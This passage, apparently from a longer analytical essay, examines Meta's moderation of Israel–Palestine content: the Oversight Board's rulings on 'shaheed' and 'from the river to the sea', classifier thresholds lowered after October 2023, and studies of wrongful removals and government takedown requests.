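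Meta's staff began reviewing the rule in 2020 but couldn't agree on a new one, so in February 2023 the company asked the Board for a non-binding advisory opinion. Meta offered three options: keep the rule, allow the word only in contexts such as news reporting, or remove the word only when it appeared with other praise or a sign of violence. The Board was finishing its work when Hamas attacked Israel. It delayed publication to check whether its advice still held, decided that it did, and published the opinion in March 2024.

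Under human rights law, a restriction on speech must be necessary and proportionate to the harm it prevents. The Board found that the rule failed this test because Meta was deleting reporting, academic discussion and ordinary mourning along with propaganda, and could target the propaganda through its existing bans on glorification, support and incitement. The Board therefore chose something close to the third option. It said Meta should remove a post that calls a designated person a shaheed only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signals: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention or call to carry or use one, or a reference to a designated event. Even then, news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation should stay up.

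In two further recommendations, the Board asked Meta to add this rule to its internal guidance and to publish examples. The other four concerned the wider policy. The Board wanted Meta to explain how it designates groups and say how many are in each tier, audit the list regularly, publish the accuracy of its classifiers in a form that can be compared between languages, and explain how it sets confidence thresholds.

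Opponents thought the Board had picked a terrible time to relax the rule. CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism online, had examined 300 Facebook posts containing "shaheed" that it had flagged as probably antisemitic. In *Shaheed* (2024), CyberWell said that praise for designated people was easy to find despite the ban. Its later examples included posts honoring Saleh al-Arouri, a founding commander of Hamas's military wing, and a group with 3,500 followers that commemorated Hezbollah fighters. CyberWell accepted that the word has legitimate uses, but argued that Meta was already failing to enforce its other rules and so couldn't rely on them to replace this one.

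The Combat Antisemitism Movement went further. JNS's *Antisemitism watchdog slams Meta’s move to end ban on ‘shaheed’* quotes the movement's chief executive, Sacha Roytman Dratwa, who called the word "an honorific term for murderers" and said that the Board's advice could look like permission to glorify murder. His definition is wrong, and CyberWell's own account contradicts it, but his warning has more force when the word is applied to designated people. Under the Board's rule, Meta should generally leave up a portrait of al-Arouri with the words "the shaheed" and no visible weapon. Many people bereaved by Hamas would see that post as praise of a murderer, and some of the people posting it would mean it that way.

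CyberWell's sample shows that the ban let a good deal of such praise through, but it can't show how common the praise is, because it consisted of posts already flagged as probably antisemitic. The rule therefore deleted news reports while missing tributes to Hamas commanders, which is a good reason to enforce the ban on glorification better but a poor one for keeping the rule. The best practical defense of the rule is that it was simple. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), which collects the company's responses, points out that reviewers may struggle to tell whether a post with a photo of an armed man is neutral discussion.

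Meta accepted five of the seven recommendations in full and two in part. It had proposed six signals of violence, including military language and support for violence against people, but adopted the Board's list of three in July 2024 after testing it on a sample of posts. Meta reported that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content, but published no figures. By October 2024 it had changed its internal guidance, and it promised to update the public policy in 2025. The current text still doesn't mention "shaheed", so users can't learn from it how Meta treats the word that has probably led it to remove more posts than any other.

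Meta was less willing to open its list and its accuracy checks to scrutiny. It published a fuller account of how it designates groups but refused to say how many are in each tier, saying the totals could be misread without the full list. It also declined to publish classifier results by language. SMEX, a digital rights organization, called the response vague and objected that the lists remained secret. Before the opinion, EFF and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law had asked for a stricter limit on automated tools. Moussa, writing for EFF, said they thought it "imperative" that these tools not remove posts for containing the word. The Board's recommendations let Meta keep using them.

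There is some evidence that the change had an effect. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) compared March–August 2024 with October 2024–April 2025, using 31,498 posts. The daily number of posts that contained "shaheed" and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%, as one would expect if Meta were deleting fewer of them. But Israel killed Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, in October 2024, as the second period began, and his death alone would have prompted many such posts. The comparison also doesn't separate news and mourning from praise, so it can't settle the argument between the Board and CyberWell.

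### "From the river to the sea"

The phrase refers to the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean, which covers Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories. Palestinians used it long before Hamas existed, but Hamas adopted it in its 2017 charter. In November 2023 three Facebook users posted it in English. One post was a comment with hashtags, another was an image of floating watermelon slices that drew about 8 million views, and the third was a Canadian community organization's statement of solidarity. Other users reported the posts as hate speech, incitement or support for terrorism. Meta left all three up, and the users who had reported them appealed to the Board.

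In the Oversight Board's *Posts That Include “From the River to the Sea”* (2024), every member agreed that the three posts broke no rule, because the posts attacked nobody, threatened nobody and didn't mention Hamas. The majority held that the phrase has no single meaning, since some people use it to call for the destruction of Israel and others for equal rights, a Palestinian state or a ceasefire. They concluded that Meta should remove a post containing the phrase only for something else in the post. A minority thought that October 7 had changed what the phrase conveys, and wanted Meta to presume that it glorifies Hamas unless the user clearly signals otherwise.

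The minority's fear is understandable, since Jewish users may hear the phrase as a defense of the massacre. But Meta had already used a presumption of guilt for "shaheed", and the burden would again fall on people who didn't think to add a disclaimer. The Board's researchers counted 82,082 uses of the phrase in English on Facebook in roughly six months after the attack, up from 1,400 in the six months before. They found no posts that explicitly called for the death of Jews or supported the attack, although Meta may already have deleted such posts. Meta checked the hashtags and found only a handful of violations, none of them because of the phrase.

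In this case, the DOI policy as written did not require Meta to remove Palestinian political speech. The case can't show how often reviewers removed the phrase by mistake, because it concerned only posts that Meta had left up. Measuring that would require data on deleted posts, which CrowdTangle, the Meta tool the researchers used, didn't include. Meta has since closed CrowdTangle. The Board asked for an equally good replacement, to be judged by a survey of its users. In late 2025, Meta said it had partly implemented the recommendation and considered it complete, but it did not report a survey.

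### What US law requires and what Meta chooses

Meta is a US company and must obey US law on terrorist groups. One statute prohibits "material support" for designated foreign terrorist organizations, and sanctions law restricts dealings with them. It is harder to say how much of the DOI policy these laws require. Brian Fishman worked on counterterrorism at Facebook and later co-founded a company that sells moderation software. In *Online Platforms’ Responses to Terrorism*, Fishman (2023) writes that sanctions law "seemingly requires" platforms to remove accounts run by designated groups or in their service. In practice, this also covers direct support such as fundraising. Platforms often go further than the law requires, and because enforcement of the law is unclear, each company decides how to interpret it and how much risk to accept.

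On this reading, the law explains why Hamas can't have a Facebook page, but not why a user can't speak well of Hamas. Meta's conduct supports this reading, since it would hardly have relaxed the rule on "shaheed", or replaced "praise" with "glorification", if it had believed that the law required the old versions. Meta's list has also gone beyond the US lists. The leaked copy from 2021 included the Democratic Front for the Liberation of Palestine, which the State Department had delisted in 1999. Meta's choice to follow the US lists also matters, because the United Nations doesn't sanction Hamas. But Meta won't consider delisting any group that the United States still designates as terrorist, so the United States would have to drop its designation of Hamas first.

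Meta still has a reason to err toward removing posts, because leaving up too much risks breaking sanctions law, and the main consequence of removing too much is annoyed users. Clearer law might change that. BSR proposed that Meta publish its understanding of its legal obligations and fund public research into what "material support" should mean on social media and whether governments should write different rules for platforms. Meta rejected the research proposal outright.

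## What does the evidence show since October 2023?

After the Hamas attack, Meta expanded its capacity to review Hebrew and Arabic posts and lowered the confidence threshold at which its software acted on posts. UPI (2023) reported that Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 pieces of content in the first three days. The figure does not measure how many of those decisions were correct.

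### Lower thresholds

Meta lowered the confidence thresholds at which its software removed posts, stopped recommending them and hid comments. According to the Oversight Board, the lower removal thresholds covered the rules on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying, and applied to content from Israel and Gaza in every language. The Board gave no figures for these thresholds. The figures that became public are for comments, which Meta hid instead of deleting.

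Meta normally hid a comment as hateful when its software was 80% certain that the comment broke the rules. After the attack, Meta lowered that threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and soon to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. A letter from US senator Elizabeth Warren to Mark Zuckerberg and Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* both give these figures, but both took them from the Wall Street Journal, so they count as one source. The tougher moderation is better confirmed than the exact figures. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*, published in December 2024, cites documents leaked by a Meta insider about tougher moderation of Palestinians' comments on Instagram. In them, an engineer warned that the change might introduce "a new bias". Meta confirmed the change and said that a "spike in hateful content" from the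 Palestinian territories had made it necessary.

A 25% threshold is very low. If the software's scores are accurate, three out of four comments that score exactly 25% are harmless. To see what can happen when a company lowers a threshold this far, suppose people post 10,000 comments and 200 of them break the rules.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking comments removed | 100 | 180 |
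| Harmless comments removed | 50 | 900 |
| Rule-breaking comments missed | 100 | 20 |
| Share of removals that are correct | 67% | 17% |

At the low threshold, the company catches 80 more violations but also removes 850 more harmless comments. The software wrongly flags only about 9% of harmless comments, but there are so many of them that they make up most of what it removes.

Meta defended the change by saying that violations had become much more common. According to Ynetnews, comments in the region had risen five- to tenfold, and the 40% threshold worked in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt but not in the Palestinian territories. Meta said it lowered the threshold to 25% there to get the same results as elsewhere. This argument has some merit. If 2,000 of the 10,000 comments in the example broke the rules, and the software made mistakes at the same rates, the low threshold would remove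 1,800 violations and about 735 harmless comments, so 71% of removals would be correct. Whether the lower threshold was reasonable therefore depends on how many comments broke the rules, which outsiders don't know.

Even so, Meta was treating people differently according to where they lived. It would hide a comment from Ramallah that scored 30%, but not one from Tel Aviv with the same score. BSR had already warned that Meta's software was probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, so Meta was relying on low scores where their accuracy mattered most. And if Meta wasn't using its Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments, as the Journal also reported, a lower threshold would have had little effect on comments in Hebrew.

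In its *Al-Shifa Hospital* ruling, the Oversight Board said that the lower threshold may have contributed to the mistaken automatic removal of the hospital video. But the classifiers' confidence had been high, so Meta might have removed the video under the old threshold too.

To limit the damage, Meta withheld the usual strikes when its software automatically removed copies of videos that staff had already judged to break the rules. The Board, citing the Christchurch Call, accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions. It considered withholding strikes helpful but insufficient. On December 11, 2023, two months after the attack, Meta still hadn't restored the old thresholds. A year later, it told the BBC that it had reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war, but didn't say when.

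### Which posts Meta removed

Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) contains the largest early collection of cases. In October 2023 the organization publicly asked social media users to report censorship of any viewpoint about Israel and Palestine. It received 1,285 reports by November 28, checked the screenshots and context, and excluded cases with too little evidence or with speech that could be incitement. That left 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries. In 1,049 of them Meta had restricted peaceful support for Palestinians, and in one it had removed a post supporting Israel.

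Meta cited its rule against spam more often than any other. In hundreds of cases it removed slogans and comments such as "Free Palestine" and "Ceasefire Now", often as spam. Software that looks for repetition might easily mistake thousands of people posting the same slogan for a spam campaign. Other removals are harder to explain. Several users posted a picture of a dead man in Gaza holding his dead daughter, both fully clothed, and Instagram removed it under its rule on nudity and sexual activity. One woman shared a screenshot of a message wishing her rape and murder, and Instagram removed her post under its rule on violence and dangerous organizations.

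Human Rights Watch also found hundreds of cases in which Meta used the DOI policy against neutral mentions of Hamas. Instagram removed a repost of a Turkish broadcaster's report that Israel had ordered a children's hospital to evacuate, presumably because the report quoted the health ministry of Gaza's Hamas-led government. The policy allows news reporting, so the removal was over-enforcement even by Meta's own rules.

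All but 27 of the 1,050 cases involved posts in English, and poor knowledge of Arabic can't explain why Meta removed the words "Free Palestine". Better language resources, which are central to the criticism of Meta's conduct in 2021, would therefore have prevented few of these mistakes. The more likely causes are the spam filters, the DOI policy and the lack of human review.

7amleh's later study, *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025* (Cristiano, 2026), found many of the same problems over a longer period. Cristiano analyzed 3,520 cases that users submitted to 7amleh between January 2021 and December 2025. Suspensions were the most common penalty, at 34% of cases, ahead of account restrictions and removals of single posts. Cristiano could identify the rule involved in only a third of cases, sometimes by inference, and in 57% of those it was the DOI policy. One journalist could not livestream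 for 90 days because of a post that cited the Israeli newspaper Haaretz on the death of Yahya Sinwar. Meta repeatedly removed an American advocacy group's posts as spam, apparently because they linked to the group's campaigns, and later restored them.

In the study, 17 cases involved the word "shaheed", including a man's tribute to his mother, whom an Israeli strike had killed. None came after July 2024, when Meta relaxed its rule on the word. The number of cases is small, but the timing is encouraging and fits the Oversight Board's view that the old rule had been causing the removals.

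Meta's mistakes also affected Israelis. After the attack, a Facebook user posted a video of an Israeli woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. According to Meta's *Hostages Kidnapped from Israel* (2023), the caption condemned the attack and asked people to share the video so everyone could see what had happened. Meta removed it under the DOI policy because it was banning images that showed victims at the moment of the attack. The Board thought this was the right default for protecting hostages' safety and dignity, but it also thought Meta should have made exceptions sooner for people condemning or reporting the kidnappings.

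Around October 20, Meta began allowing such videos, but only from accounts on its cross-check lists, which get extra protection against mistaken removals. It let everyone else post them from November 16. The Board ruled on the hostage and Al-Shifa videos together, in 12 days, and found that Meta should have left both up with a warning screen. It also objected that Meta had stopped recommending them to other users. The Times of Israel's *Oversight Board rules Facebook wrongfully removed 2 Israel-Hamas war posts* quotes Meta's reply that it would do nothing further, since it had already restored the posts and the Board had made no recommendations.

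### How often it happened

These collections of complaints are good evidence that certain mistakes happened repeatedly, but they can't show how common the mistakes were. Calculating an error rate requires the total number of decisions Meta made. If Meta made 10,000 decisions about pro-Palestinian posts in those weeks, 1,049 wrongful ones would be about 10% of the total, compared with about 0.01% if it made 10 million. The real number of mistakes was certainly higher than 1,049, since most users never heard of Human Rights Watch's request, but nobody outside Meta knows how much higher.

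The ratio of 1,049 to 1 doesn't measure how Meta treated the two sides. People who follow a human rights organization that often criticizes Israel are more likely to support Palestinians, and Human Rights Watch posted its Hebrew request for cases only on X. It warned that its cases don't necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship, and acknowledged that Meta allows "a significant amount of pro-Palestinian expression". A general ban on such views is therefore implausible, though Meta could still have removed far too many posts expressing them.

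Cristiano's dataset is also limited because only 620 of its 3,520 cases came with a screenshot of both Meta's decision and the content it concerned, so in most cases the researchers couldn't judge the content for themselves. Cristiano accepts that the data can't show whether Meta is more likely to err on Palestinian content than on other content, but still calls the result an "intentional erasure" of Palestinians' digital presence. Kishtwari (2026), in *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds*, reports that Nashif of 7amleh said the result reflected "structural bias and racism". But complaints from people who believe Meta wronged them can't establish Meta's intent.

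The study's most striking comparison is weaker than it looks. Before October 7, Meta admitted to wrongly removing content in 14 cases, or 0.8% of 7amleh's appeals. Afterward it did so in 248, or 23%. Cristiano concludes that Meta's moderation became less accurate, but Meta had also become more willing to reply, leaving 32% of appeals unanswered compared with 59% before. This doesn't explain the whole increase, since admissions also rose from 2% to 34% of the appeals Meta answered. The bigger difficulty is that Meta restored the content or account in 30% of cases, up only from 24%. Before the war, Meta had evidently restored hundreds of posts and accounts without calling their removal a mistake, so most of the jump in admissions is probably a change in what Meta wrote to 7amleh.

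The rise in restorations is still consistent with lower thresholds causing more mistakes. But the thresholds can't be the only explanation, because the later period lasted more than two years and Meta reversed its emergency measures at some point during it.

The BBC measured engagement (comments, reactions and shares) instead of relying on complaints. It compared news organizations' Facebook pages in the year before the attack and the year after. Engagement fell by 77% on 20 Palestinian pages, but rose by 37% on 20 Israeli pages and by nearly 100% on 30 Arabic-language pages based elsewhere. The comparison rules out two explanations, that people had lost interest in the war or that Facebook was suppressing news in Arabic generally. It doesn't prove that Meta's moderation caused the drop. Communications blackouts cut off many readers in Gaza, for instance, and Meta said that pages posting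 only about the war were more likely to lose engagement. But a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance, and it is the best evidence so far that the problem went beyond individual mistakes.

Meta denies that it deliberately suppressed anyone. When users complained in October 2023 that their Instagram stories were reaching fewer people, Fortune (2023) reported that Meta blamed a bug that "affected accounts equally around the globe" and had nothing to do with the subject of the posts. Meta also told Scripps News that with so many users reporting content, it might remove harmless posts in error. Both statements may be true, but users kept reporting lost reach after Meta said it had fixed the bug. Many only suspected that Meta was hiding their posts, though Human Rights Watch received figures from some of them showing a sudden drop in views. A worldwide bug also can't explain a threshold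 that Meta set only for the Palestinian territories. Another bug, in Instagram's translation software, did not affect everyone equally, because it inserted the word "terrorist" into some Palestinians' profiles. Meta apologized for that bug.

### What stayed up

While Meta was removing harmless posts, users complained that it was leaving hateful ones online. Human Rights Watch didn't study this systematically, but users sent it comments that Instagram had reviewed and kept. One said "Make Gaza a parking lot", and another hoped that Israel would wipe Palestine off the map. Israelis had similar complaints. Ynetnews described Hamas supporters taunting and laughing in comments about people Hamas had murdered or kidnapped. In response, Meta changed its default settings so that fewer strangers could comment on posts from the region. Meta had also left up the posts that CyberWell gave as examples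 of praise for Hamas commanders.

Lower thresholds should have reduced the number of violations Meta missed, but only where its software could recognize them. A classifier that fails to recognize a threat in Hebrew, or a coded insult about Jews in Arabic, will give the post a low score. That post may then stay up even at a 25% threshold, while the software hides harmless ones. So Meta quite possibly removed too much and too little at the same time.

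### How removals destroy evidence

Kayyali's concern about deleted evidence applies especially to Gaza, where Israel has kept most foreign journalists out and residents have filmed much of what the world has seen. When Meta removes a video, investigators can no longer find it by searching, and they lose the information around it, such as the time of posting, neighbors' comments and the account's other posts. Suspending an account hides everything posted on it. Meta told the Oversight Board that it keeps content that breaks its rules for one year. A video removed in November 2023 could be permanently deleted by the end of 2024, and war crimes cases often take much longer than that.

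An investigator could ask Meta to save a video within that year, but would first have to know that the video existed. Archives such as Mnemonic can only copy posts they find before removal, which is harder when software removes a post soon after it goes up. The person who filmed the video may still have the original, unless they have lost their phone or died.

The Board asked Meta to preserve potential evidence of atrocities for longer and make it more accessible. Meta replied in December 2023 that it was in the "final stages" of developing an approach. Neither the Board nor Human Rights Watch identified a prosecution that had failed because a post had been deleted, but such a case would be very hard to document, since the people who needed the post might never know it had existed.

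### Requests from the Israeli government

Israel's Cyber Unit asks Meta to remove posts under Meta's own rules and doesn't seek a court order. If Meta agrees, it removes the post worldwide, whereas a removal under Israeli law should apply only in Israel. Meta doesn't tell the user that a government was involved, and it leaves these requests out of its regular transparency reports. According to Human Rights Watch, the Cyber Unit made 5,990 requests to platforms in 2021, about 90% of them to Facebook and Instagram. Meta reported 291 restrictions under Israeli law that year.

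The pace of requests increased after the attack. By mid-November 2023, Israeli prosecutors had sent platforms about 9,500 requests, nearly 60% of them to Meta, and an Israeli official said that platforms had complied with 94%. Human Rights Watch sees this as apparent deference to the government, but compliance could also be high because the Cyber Unit was mostly reporting real incitement and Hamas propaganda. Someone independent would have to look at the posts to tell the difference.

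These requests seem to have directly caused only a small part of the removals. Meta received roughly 5,700 of them in more than five weeks, and acted on 795,000 pieces of content in the first three days. But one request could have led to further removals if Meta added the video to the database it uses to find and remove copies. Meta promised in 2021 to publish figures on government requests of this kind, but its last update on the BSR recommendations, in 2025, listed the work as in progress.

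### Meta's January 2025 changes

On January 7, 2025, Meta said it had been removing too much content. It announced that it would focus its automated enforcement on illegal and high-severity violations, including terrorism, and generally wait for a user's report before acting on less serious ones. It also relaxed its rules on hateful conduct and ended its fact-checking program in the United States.

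This could help with some of the mistakes that Human Rights Watch found, such as Facebook treating a complaint about the killing of babies as bullying and removing it. It helps much less with posts that mention Hamas, because Meta kept automatic enforcement for terrorism, and the DOI policy still accounted for 48% of 7amleh's cases after October 7 in which Cristiano could identify a rule. Palestinians may therefore face two problems, with software still searching their posts for support for terrorism while Meta does less about abuse directed at them. Jewish users also face Meta's weaker action against abuse.

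Meta had tightened its rules on one kind of hate speech in July 2024, when it began removing more attacks on "Zionists" where the word stands for Jews or Israelis, such as calls for harm and dehumanizing comparisons. Cristiano thinks this catches legitimate criticism of a political movement, and cites an Israeli activist whose account Meta suspended in November 2025 over two reposts. One was a video of the historian Ilan Pappé calling for equal citizenship, which is ordinary political speech. But the activist's caption said "Zi0s" wanted supremacy, which some Jewish users would reasonably take as an insult to them. The case is therefore less clear than Cristiano suggests, though suspending the whole account still seems excessive.

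Cristiano doesn't report separate totals for 2025, so it's unclear whether wrongful removals became less common after the announcement, but they did continue. In April 2025, Meta removed a journalist's post that quoted Hamas's response to a ceasefire proposal, and a news page's report on the funeral of a man killed in an Israeli raid in Nablus. It restored both after appeals.
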